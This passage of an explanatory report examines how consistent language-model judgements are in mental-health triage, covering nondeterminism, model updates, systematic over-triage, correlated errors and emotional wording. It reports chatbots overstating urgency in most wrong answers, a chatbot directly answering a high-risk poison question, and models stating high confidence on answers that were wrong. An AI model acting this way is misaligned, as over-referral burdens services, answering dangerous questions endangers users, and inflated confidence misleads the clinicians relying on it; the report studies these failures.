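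Setting the temperature to zero should make a model repeat its answer to the same case, but in practice the answers often still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 both times and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model computes its probabilities from an enormous number of such sums.

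Rounding would not make the model's answers vary if the additions were always done in the same order. But servers process many people's requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the sums depends on the size of the batch. The same question can therefore produce slightly different probabilities when the service is busy than when it is quiet. These differences can change the model's answer, much as tiredness can change a person's judgement, which is an example of occasion noise.

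To measure the effect, the engineers asked Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 pieces of text, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 texts came out the same. The fix makes the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

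Two replies can differ in wording and still give the same judgement, as when one says "Queens" and the other says "New York City". Rounding can change a triage code only if two codes are almost equally probable or if an early difference in wording changes the rest of the reply. The risk is probably greatest for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences near the start can lead such a model to follow a different line of reasoning and can affect its accuracy.

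### When the model itself changes

A service can also become inconsistent over months when the company behind it replaces the model. For example, one version might code Alex as B every time in March, and its successor might code her as C every time in June. Each version would pass a repeat test, even though the service's answer had changed.

Answers can change a lot between versions of a model. Hanss (2025), in *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, gave three OpenAI models the same 150 questions from an exam preparation book. On the first attempt, GPT-3.5 answered 87 correctly and its successor GPT-4 answered 126, so at least 39 answers changed. Although accuracy improved, anyone relying on the old answers would have needed to know about the change.

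A company could change a model without changing its name, and people outside the company would often have no way to know. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three chatbots through their ordinary websites, which displayed a name such as GPT-5.5 Instant but no identifier for the exact version.

A model's answers can also depend on the software around it. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* reports that chatbots answered the riskiest questions directly 24.8% of the time through the interfaces that software developers use, and 4.6% of the time in the apps that the public uses. Companies probably add instructions or filters to their apps, and they can change these without changing the model. A hospital that tests a model through a developer interface and then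 offers it to patients through an app, or the reverse, may get quite different behaviour.

Staff at a human triage service also change, but usually a few at a time. When a model is updated, every call switches to the new version at once, and a repeat test that lasts one afternoon would miss the change.

### What happens when researchers repeat the question

Chatbots can be very consistent in whether they answer a question directly. Ryan McBain, a policy researcher at the research organisation RAND, and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots 100 times each. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds*, they did this in October 2024 with ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models. Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky each question was. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe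 for suicide risk assessment?* reports that ChatGPT and Claude answered the very-low-risk questions directly every time, and that none of the three ever gave a direct answer to a very-high-risk one.

A hundred matching answers are much better evidence of consistency than ten. A chatbot that gave a different kind of answer 3% of the time would give the same kind 100 times in a row only about once in 20 attempts. With ten repeats, it could give a different kind as much as 26% of the time and still produce a full set of matching answers about as often.

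But the chatbots were also consistent where they should not have been. ChatGPT answered one high-risk question about poisons 100 times out of 100, according to a team member in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025).

In Euronews (2025), McBain describes "significant variability" in the responses to questions of intermediate risk. This mostly refers to differences between chatbots and a poor match with the clinicians' ratings, rather than to one chatbot giving different answers from run to run. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that the odds of a direct answer were about twice as high for Claude as for ChatGPT, and about a tenth as high for Gemini as for ChatGPT. In Kahneman's terms this is level noise, and it means that whether a person gets a direct answer depends partly on which app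 they open.

The models were less consistent on Hanss's exam questions, which are a little closer to clinical judgement than choosing whether to answer a question. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.6. GPT-4 gave the same answer all ten times for 90% of the questions it got right on the first attempt and 25% of those it got wrong. For GPT-4o, the figures were 82% and 26%. GPT-3.5 did so for only 10% of the questions it got right and none of those it got wrong.

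So repetition is some evidence of correctness. By these figures, when GPT-4 gave the same answer throughout, it was right about 95% of the time, compared with only about 40% for its first answer when it changed its answer at least once. The prompts listed the model's previous answers, which may have encouraged it to repeat itself or to try something new, so the exact percentages might not hold for independent conversations. The models may also have seen the questions in training, since they were publicly available.

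A model's stated confidence was a much worse guide to whether its answer was correct. Hanss asked the models to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to answer each question well. GPT-4o rated every question above 70, whether or not it then answered correctly. GPT-4 rated most questions below 20, including most of those it got right. Neither model's ratings predicted correctness.

Xiao and colleagues ran a test much closer to triage, with newer models. In July 2026 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao 90 questions about depression in later life, written from the viewpoint of an older person, a relative or a carer. The right response ranged from support at home to immediate emergency care. Ten days later, the researchers asked 30 of the questions again in new conversations. Two psychiatrists judged the advice without knowing which chatbot had written each reply, and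 a third settled important disagreements. They ignored wording changes that would not affect what the person did next.

| Chatbot and model | Same advice in both rounds | Major change in urgency | Acceptable urgency in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 27 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 72 of 90 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 25 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 65 of 90 |
| Doubao (Seed2.0 Pro) | 22 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 55 of 90 |

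A major change meant a difference of at least two of the five levels of urgency, or a switch between emergency assessment and routine or home care. Even one such change in 30 is worrying when each person asks only once. Because the sample is small, the true rate of consistent advice for ChatGPT could plausibly lie anywhere between 74% and 97%. Asking twice also misses much of the instability. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% will contradict itself in only 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18).

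The chatbots repeated their advice more often than they got the urgency right. When a question called for immediate emergency care, ChatGPT recommended something less urgent 17% of the time, Gemini 27% and Doubao 37%.

The largest test used real patients' records, though from general emergency care rather than mental health. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested models on records of 16,107 visits by adults who had walked into a German emergency department. The models assigned each patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index, a standard triage scale, using the complaint, vital signs and other details that nurses had recorded. In repeat runs, the output varied substantially in 23% of cases. A service would probably not consider that consistent, even if many of the changes were between neighbouring levels.

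Agreement with the nurses' codes also ranged widely, from a weighted kappa of 0.18 to 0.75. Only a prompt that led the model through the decision step by step produced agreement at the top of that range, which is close to what other studies report between human raters. Benning and colleagues conclude that this kind of prompting seems to matter more than a model's design or size. The checklist used in Norway and Sweden similarly helped staff agree about the risk of violence. But a prompt that brings a model's codes closer to the nurses' does not necessarily make the model repeat its answers more often.

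The emergency study also supports Hanss's finding about confidence. Most models were overconfident, and the average gap between their stated confidence and their rate of agreement with the nurses ranged from about 10 to 36 percentage points.

None of these researchers compared the models with clinicians who judged the same cases twice. That comparison would be awkward to run, because a clinician may remember a striking case and repeat the earlier code, while a model in a new conversation normally has no memory of the previous one.

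### Answers that should fit together

A model can repeat every answer exactly and still give answers that don't make sense together. For instance, in ten out of ten runs, it might rate the risk to Alex as negligible and also say that someone must see her within two hours.

Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, looked for this kind of mismatch in disability assessment. In Poland, a board decides whether a disabled person needs constant or long-term care, and the decision affects which benefits the family can get. The researchers wrote fictional cases about people with conditions such as autism and ADHD. Eighteen physicians and 17 psychologists each judged ten of them. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged 20 cases three times each. For every case, they rated how well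 the person functioned from 1 to 5, then answered yes or no to the question about care.

One would expect lower ratings to go with more yeses. The researchers found no significant relationship between the two, either among the experts or among the models, and concluded that both groups were inconsistent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with so few raters the analysis could easily have missed a real relationship. It also seems to compare each rater's overall ratings with their total number of yeses. By that measure, a psychologist who rates everybody's functioning generously but answers yes for the three people they rated lowest would look inconsistent, even though their judgements are coherent.

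Physicians and psychologists rated functioning about equally, but psychologists said yes in an average of 5.4 cases out of ten, compared with 3.7 for physicians and 3.6 for the models. The legal test depends on whether someone can meet their "basic life needs" without help. In interviews, most physicians took this phrase to mean things like eating, dressing and walking, while most psychologists included communication and relationships. The models' definitions mostly resembled the physicians'. A rater's rating of functioning and yes-or-no answer may therefore seem to conflict because of how the rater reads one phrase in the regulations, and asking the same question again would not reveal this.

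The models' descriptions of themselves were no better a guide to their decisions here than their stated confidence was to their accuracy on the exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included communication in its definition of basic needs but did not answer yes more often as a result. On a questionnaire about willingness to admit error, the models averaged 41 out of 45 and the experts 29, but neither group's scores were detectably linked to its decisions.

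The study produced one result in the models' favour. Some versions of the cases included a photograph of an unhappy-looking person, and others put the bad news first. Neither change significantly affected the models or the experts, though Wodziński and colleagues concede that the changes may have been too subtle.

### Why repetition is the easy part

Repeatability is the easiest part of the consistency claim to satisfy because the answers don't have to be right, as with the judge who coded every call one step too low. Engineers can make a model repeat its answers almost perfectly just by setting its temperature to zero and fixing the order in which it adds numbers.

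Setting the temperature to zero can hide useful information. Suppose a model gives code B a probability of 51% and code C 49%. At a temperature of zero it will print B every time, and the clinician won't know how close the decision was. Ten runs at a temperature of 1 would probably produce a mixture of Bs and Cs, which is a good reason for a person to look at the case again. A service that values consistency too highly could easily lose this warning.

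Repeating a case also does not reveal a consistent bias, because a biased model can give similar ratings each time. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* had three models rate 48 possible replies to people with suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.98 from one run to another, but it rated 40 of the 48 replies as more appropriate than expert suicidologists did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings correlated at 0.99, and it rated 39 replies as more appropriate than the experts did.

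Repeat tests also use identical text, which a real triage service almost never receives. If Jane rang back an hour later about the same threat, she would use different words and perhaps sound calmer. A model that had passed every repeat test might then still give Alex a different code.

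## When a steady model is steadily wrong

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots from eight companies in March 2026. The chatbots rarely changed their answers, but 47% of the answers were wrong, nearly always because they were too urgent.

Two psychiatrists on the team picked 28 kinds of case, such as depression in a parent who is struggling to look after young children. For each kind, GPT-5.4 wrote one vignette at each of four levels of urgency, for a total of 112. A routine case needs only self-care or an appointment the person has already booked. An intermediate case needs an assessment within a week, an urgent case within 24 to 48 hours, and an emergency immediately. One of the psychiatrists checked every vignette and rejected none. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned the vignettes into messages from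 the patient or someone close to them, typically about 560 words long. Each chatbot read each message and chose a level of urgency.

The messages were meant to contain every fact that mattered, so a chatbot did not have to notice that something was missing or ask about it. That makes the task easier than Jane's phone call about Alex. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest at the time but now have successors, and older ones such as GPT-4o.

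### Comparing the chatbots' consistency with the clinicians'

The researchers sent the same messages to 13 of the chatbots two more times. The intraclass correlation across the three runs was 0.971, and all three answers matched 91% of the time. The researchers also asked 50 clinicians to rate the vignettes, and five to eight clinicians rated each one. The clinicians' kappa was only 0.502, and two clinicians who rated the same vignette chose the same level 63% of the time.

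The chatbots' 0.971 and the clinicians' 0.502 don't show that the chatbots are far more consistent, because, as with the emotional intelligence tests, the first figure compares a chatbot with itself and the second compares different people with one another. The statistics differ too, because an intraclass correlation counts near misses as partial agreement and this kappa counts them as disagreement. The chatbots' kappa across runs was 0.916, which allows a comparison using the same statistic but still measures a chatbot's agreement with itself.

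A fairer comparison is between agreement among the clinicians and agreement among the chatbots. The most accurate chatbot got 72% of cases right and the least accurate 42%, so they could have agreed on at most about 70% of cases. That limit isn't far above the clinicians' 63%, though it applies to the pair with the widest gap in accuracy.

The clinicians may not be representative of a triage team either. Only one was recorded as a psychiatrist, and 38 had an unknown or unspecific specialty. The clinicians spent an average of less than two minutes on each vignette. Experienced mental health triage nurses might agree with one another more.

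### Errors that lean towards urgency

| Level of the case | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 46% | 54% | not possible |
| Intermediate | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Urgent | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Emergency | 94% | not possible | 6% |

Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. On average, the chatbots' answers were 0.47 of a level too urgent, and all 15 chatbots tended to overstate urgency. They did worst on intermediate cases, getting 19.6% right, compared with the 25% expected from picking levels at random. Four chatbots, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got all 28 intermediate cases wrong.

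Under-triage was the rarer but more dangerous error. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time by recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B accounted for 14 of the 23, and seven chatbots missed none. Because the misses cluster in a few models and cases, the true rate for similar chatbots and cases could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8% to 15.9%.

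Seven of the 15 chatbots missed the same emergency, in which a person with severe panic disorder had eaten too little for five days, had hardly slept and could not stay safe without supervision. Their explanations mostly cited the lack of a suicidal plan, psychosis or obvious medical collapse. Chatbots seem to look for a few well-known signs of an emergency and give too little weight to a general inability to cope. In a more alarming case, Llama 4 Maverick recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours for someone who was hearing voices that gave commands, had gone after a neighbour with a hunting knife and had tried to break in.

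A clinician could not have spotted these misses from the chatbots' stated confidence, which was high for all 23 and for 96% of answers overall. Hanss found much the same with GPT-4o on exam questions.

Some of the apparent lean towards urgency may come from the reference levels rather than the chatbots. GPT-5.4 wrote each vignette to a target level, which became the reference, but clinicians often rated the middle cases higher. At least 75% of clinicians agreed on a level for 11 of the vignettes written as intermediate, and for five of those they chose urgent. Across all vignettes with that much agreement, 36% of the chatbots' answers were too urgent by the original levels, but only 23% were by the clinicians' levels. Missed emergencies were more common by the clinicians' levels, at 35 of 430 (8.1%). So the chatbots probably lean towards urgency, but by less than 0.47 of a level.

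The models' tendency to overstate urgency does not seem to come from the triage instructions. When the researchers removed the definitions of the triage levels and just asked for advice about next steps, 40% of answers were still too urgent and 1.4% were not urgent enough. Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 25 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored five points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.

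An earlier study, *Potential of ChatGPT in youth mental health emergency triage* (Thotapalli, Yilanli and colleagues, 2025), found a similar bias in older models. Thotapalli and colleagues wrote 22 vignettes to resemble calls from worried carers, and later excluded one. In August and September 2024 they gave them to GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and compared the answers with those of two nurse practitioners. Weighted kappa was 0.77 on whether to admit the patient, 0.78 on risk and 0.76 on urgency. Whenever a model and the nurses disagreed about admission, the model recommended admission and the nurses did not. The paper gives the number of these needless admissions as four in one place and six in another.

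That record looks better than the 15 chatbots', but the study was much smaller. The models recommended admission in only about a quarter of their answers, so they had roughly a dozen chances to miss someone. Even if they missed 5.5% of emergencies, as the later chatbots did, they would have had an even chance of missing none. We also can't tell whether a kappa of 0.77 is high without knowing how well the two nurses agreed with each other. The models were also not very steady. When Thotapalli and colleagues ran the vignettes three more times, the risk ratings differed in about 24% of cases, although admission and urgency differed in only about 3%.

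### Good ranking, different thresholds

A model can choose the wrong level because it ranks cases in the wrong order of seriousness, or because it ranks them correctly but sets the cutoffs between levels in the wrong places. To separate the two, Weilnhammer and colleagues used Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings match, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The chatbots all scored between 0.79 and 0.87 against the reference levels, even though their accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%. So they ranked cases about equally well and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs.

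This kind of fault is easier to correct than a failure to recognise danger. A service might learn, for example, that one chatbot's "urgent" usually means an intermediate case, and read the answer that way. For each chatbot, the researchers found the relabelling that made the most answers correct without changing their order. They then applied the same relabellings to the chatbots' answers to new messages that GPT-5.4 had written about the same cases. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%, and none of the 13 chatbots in this test caught fewer emergencies than before.

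The correction therefore still worked when the wording changed, but it might not work for different patients. It also can't help where a chatbot gives the same answer to two different kinds of case, since relabelling that answer can't separate them.

Decision theory offers one explanation for why models that rank cases equally well draw different lines. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, treat triage as a choice between two risks. Suppose the probability that someone needs emergency care is p. Keeping them at home has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed emergency. Sending them in has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a needless referral. Sending them in is the better choice when the first of these is larger, which means when

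p > cost of a needless referral / (cost of a needless referral + cost of a missed emergency)

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold for referral is a 1/11 chance of an emergency, or about 9%. If it is only twice as bad, the threshold is 1/3. Two models could both put the chance that Alex needs emergency care at 20%, but the one using the 9% threshold would send her to hospital and the one using 1/3 would not.

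Yamin and colleagues tested GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models, including Claude Fable 5, on written general-medicine cases from an earlier study in which ChatGPT Health had missed about half of the emergencies. They asked each model for the probability of an emergency in one conversation and a recommendation in another. The four main models gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. But the weight their recommendations implied for a missed emergency, relative to a false alarm, varied widely, even between settings of the same model that differed only in how much it reasoned before answering.

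When the prompt stated a cost ratio, most of the models moved their thresholds in the right direction. The Claude models moved theirs less than the ratio required, and some of the models barely moved theirs when they answered without reasoning first.

These results make the tendency to over-triage psychiatric cases look less like a plain mistake. A chatbot that sends too many people for urgent assessment may be treating a missed emergency as much worse than a wasted appointment, and many clinicians would agree with that weighting. For every emergency they missed, the 15 chatbots gave about 33 answers that were too urgent, and those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. But no clinician or service chose that balance. A crisis team with two nurses on a night shift might prefer a different one, because each needless visit delays somebody else's.

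### Why repeating a biased judgement does not help

The formula for total error given earlier, bias² + noise², also shows how much repeating a judgement can help. To derive it, let e be the error of one judgement, measured in levels of urgency. It has a fixed part b, the bias, and a random part n, which averages out to zero over many judgements. Squaring gives

e² = (b + n)² = b² + 2bn + n²

Over many judgements the middle term averages zero, because n does. The average of n² is the variance of the noise, which is the square of its standard deviation. That leaves

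mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

Averaging several independent judgements divides the noise variance by the number of judgements, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share.

If a model with a bias of 0.47 has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, its mean squared error is 0.47² + 0.1², or 0.231. A clinician with no bias but noise of 0.6 would have an error of 0.6², or 0.36, so one answer from the model is better on average than one from the clinician. But if three such clinicians judged the case independently, the average of their answers would have an error of 0.36 / 3, or 0.12, about half the model's. Averaging three runs of the model would lower its error only to 0.224.

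Only the 0.47 comes from data. Both noise figures and the clinician's lack of bias are invented, and the real numbers may make the model look worse. Pairs of clinicians in the 15-chatbot study disagreed 37% of the time. If they always disagreed by a single level, their noise would be about 0.43 levels (the noise variance is half the average squared difference between two judges). The chatbots' mean squared error was at least 0.54, because about 746 of their 1,674 answers were wrong by one level and another 40 by two or more. That is more than twice the 0.23 in the example.

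The example is too generous because it assumes that a model is wrong by the same amount on every case. In fact, the chatbots overshot by 0.86 of a level on intermediate cases and by 0.48 on urgent ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, add a term for this. For the average of N runs of one model,

mean squared error = bias² + variance of the stable error across cases + noise variance / N

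Averaging more runs reduces only the part of the error that varies randomly from run to run. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 15 small, openly available models on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, and collected 2.5 million answers. Averaging 30 runs of the same model typically reduced the error by 1.7%. If the runs had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. When each run revised its answer after being given the others', the answers became much closer together but hardly more accurate.

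Those were not clinical questions, but the psychiatric cases gave a similar result. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised the chatbots' accuracy from 50.6% to 51.7% and the share of emergencies they caught from 94.3% to 94.9%.

More seriously, the formula counts errors in both directions equally. Telling someone in an emergency to wait two days is an error of one level, and so is seeing an urgent case at once. No triage service would treat these as equally bad. Counting missed emergencies more heavily would improve the model's position in the example, because the model mostly errs upwards, and worsen that of the unbiased clinician, who errs downwards as much as upwards. The size of the change depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm, which is the same ratio that sets the threshold.

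### Second opinions from similar models

A clinician who is unsure about a code can ask a colleague. Asking the same model again is a poor substitute, because it will mostly give the same answer. Asking another company's model may not help either, because different models often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Pairs from the same company matched a little more often than other pairs. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, even across companies, so better models may not fix the problem.

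Survey statisticians have a formula for what such a panel is worth. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they carry as much information as this many independent judges:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that above 2.6. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth four to six. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong.

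The correlation may be higher on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. A majority vote can also do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions and the best single model on 90%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98%.

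Choosing models from different families may help only a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of models on true and false claims, reading each model's judgements from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36). But both models in a pair accepted a false claim 8.9% of the time when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family, and a second method of reading the models reversed that small advantage.

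Gorbett and colleagues also give a formula for how often two judges miss the same thing. If each has an error rate of p and their errors have a correlation of r, the rate is

both wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Suppose two chatbots each miss 5.5% of emergencies. Out of 1,000 emergencies, the first misses 55. If their errors were independent, the second would also miss about three of those 55. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, it would miss about 19. The 0.3 comes from a different task, since nobody seems to have measured the correlation for psychiatric triage. In this example, the second chatbot would still catch most of the emergencies the first one missed, but the number that both miss would be about six times what it would be if their errors were independent.

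The psychiatric cases show signs of shared error. Seven of the 15 chatbots missed the same emergency, a person with panic disorder. This would almost never happen if each chatbot missed 5.5% of emergencies independently. All 15 also leaned towards urgency, so averaging their answers would leave a bias of 0.47.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, found something similar with newer systems, including Claude Fable 5 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. They gave seven systems 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic ones with X-rays. All seven failed on 11 cases, often because they missed the same thing in the same image. But the researchers had picked cases they expected to fool AI, so the selection itself accounts for some of the shared failure. Any two systems passed or failed together on 74% of the cases, only modestly more than the 67% expected if their failures were independent.

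### When many services rely on one model

Shared error matters more as more services use the same model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied this problem in hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two employers each hire one person, choosing in random order. Each can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both employers the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second employer has to take the best person left on the first employer's list, whereas its own evaluator would rank the candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the algorithm can be good enough for each employer to prefer it whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

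Triage services do not compete for patients, so the proof does not directly apply to them. The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave.

An average can look fine while the same people lose out everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but when each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none.

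Disagreement between clinicians is unfair, but it gives people a second chance. In Allegheny County, a relative turned down by one delegate might have persuaded a more lenient delegate. If every crisis line in a region used the same model, a family that called several of them about a person with severe panic disorder might hear "within 48 hours" each time, and reasonably be reassured by the agreement.

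A clinician is probably a better second reader than another model. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that clinicians make mistakes when they are tired and give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently, while a model may change its answer when the same facts come in a different order. But models learn from text that clinicians wrote and may repeat some of the same mistakes, so a service has to test both on the same cases. As a rough check, 17 of the 23 emergencies missed in the 15-chatbot study involved vignettes that at least three quarters of the clinicians had rated as emergencies. A clinician who judged those cases without seeing the chatbot's answer would probably have caught most of them.

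## How emotional tone and wording move the answer

Emotional text in a conversation can change a language model's judgement. The effect is almost zero on exam questions but can be large enough to change a triage decision, and borderline cases seem the most susceptible.

### How earlier text affects a later judgement

A model's input includes the whole conversation so far. If Jane began by describing another client's suicide, that description would still be in the input when the model chose a code for Alex, though training may teach a model to give irrelevant text little weight.

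A small effect of wording matters most when a decision is already close. Suppose that after reading a calm account, a model gives code B a probability of 45% and code C 55%. If more distressed wording raises the odds of B by half, the probability of B rises to about 55%, and at a temperature of zero the model's answer changes from C to B. If B had started at 5%, the same change in odds would raise it only to about 7%, and the answer would stay at C.

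This resembles a mood, because a judgement can change for reasons unrelated to the case. But a clinician who has just heard something terrible is still affected by it on the next call, while a model that handles each caller in a new conversation starts afresh, unless the software carries over notes from earlier ones. This gives the model an advantage between callers, though not within a single conversation.

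### Emotion in the narrator's account

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested whether a single emotion word changes a moral judgement. They took 4,678 contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. GPT-5.1 rewrote each situation twice, once adding a positive emotion and once a negative one. In one example, a parent who cuts a teenage daughter off from the internet feels relief in one version and sadness in the other. Seven models rated every version separately on a scale from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

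The researchers also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of two reasonable and two unreasonable claims, and gave all four claims in a group the same emotion. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary, but not because one has cheated on him. The last two columns of the table show how often the unreasonable claims then received higher ratings than the reasonable ones.

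| Model | Mean shift, positive emotion | Mean shift, negative emotion | Order reversed, positive emotion | Order reversed, negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |
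| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |

Positive emotions mostly raised the ratings and negative ones mostly lowered them, but the effect was much smaller in the stronger models. GPT-5.1's average rating hardly changed, but its ratings of individual situations often moved up or down, and these shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Some of that movement may be ordinary variation between runs. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash now have successors, which may be steadier.

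Not every emotion shifted judgements in the expected direction. Remorse made an act more acceptable and relief made it less so. Saim and Jiang think the models learned this from human writing, in which people tend to forgive those who are sorry and suspect those who seem relieved to have got away with something. A human judge might reason the same way and sometimes be right. Some of the rewritten sentences also made the emotion a motive, with phrases such as "out of" anger. Punishing a child out of anger is arguably a different act from doing it out of compassion, so some of these shifts may be sound moral judgement rather than error.

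Four people also rated all three versions of 100 situations. Their ratings averaged 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one, so they did not share the models' pattern. This comparison is weak, partly because one of the four rated the negative versions 0.85 points higher than the originals, a bigger shift than either GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Flash showed. People who see all three versions may also remember their first rating and stick to it, while the models rated each version without seeing the others.

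The experiment varied the narrator's stated emotion, as if a mediator heard about the same act from a remorseful parent and from a proud one. It didn't vary the judge's own mood, so it can't show whether models are steadier than people whose moods change.

Other researchers have found much smaller effects. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise in front of questions from six standard tests. They ran three openly available models at a temperature of zero. Accuracy barely changed on school mathematics and medical exam questions, though the effects varied more on questions about social situations. Stronger wording, such as "I am extremely afraid", had only slightly more effect than milder wording. Sentences written by people gave the same general result as those written by GPT-4o.

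One likely reason for the difference is that a maths problem has a definite answer, so a frightened opening sentence can do little to change it, while a model's answer to a contested moral question may already be close to switching. Average accuracy can also stay steady while individual answers change, if an emotion makes some right and others wrong. Zhao and colleagues found a hint of this when they trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question. It improved accuracy more reliably than any fixed emotion did, which could happen only if the choice of emotion changed some of the answers.

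### Making a model "anxious"

A closer parallel to mood is to give a model distressing text before asking it about something else. Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4 between November 2023 and March 2024, in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*. They used a standard human anxiety questionnaire, which has 20 statements such as "I am tense" and is scored from 20 to 80. GPT-4 averaged 30.8 without any other text, which counts as little or no anxiety in a person. The average rose to 67.8, well into the range for high anxiety, when each statement followed a first-person account of a trauma, such as a road accident or an attack by a stranger. An account of a military trauma raised the score most, to 77.2.

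Adding a relaxation exercise after the trauma brought the average down to 44.4, still well above where it started. Neutral text moved the average less in both directions, so the emotional content mattered, not just the extra length. The temperature was zero, so random sampling can't explain the change either.

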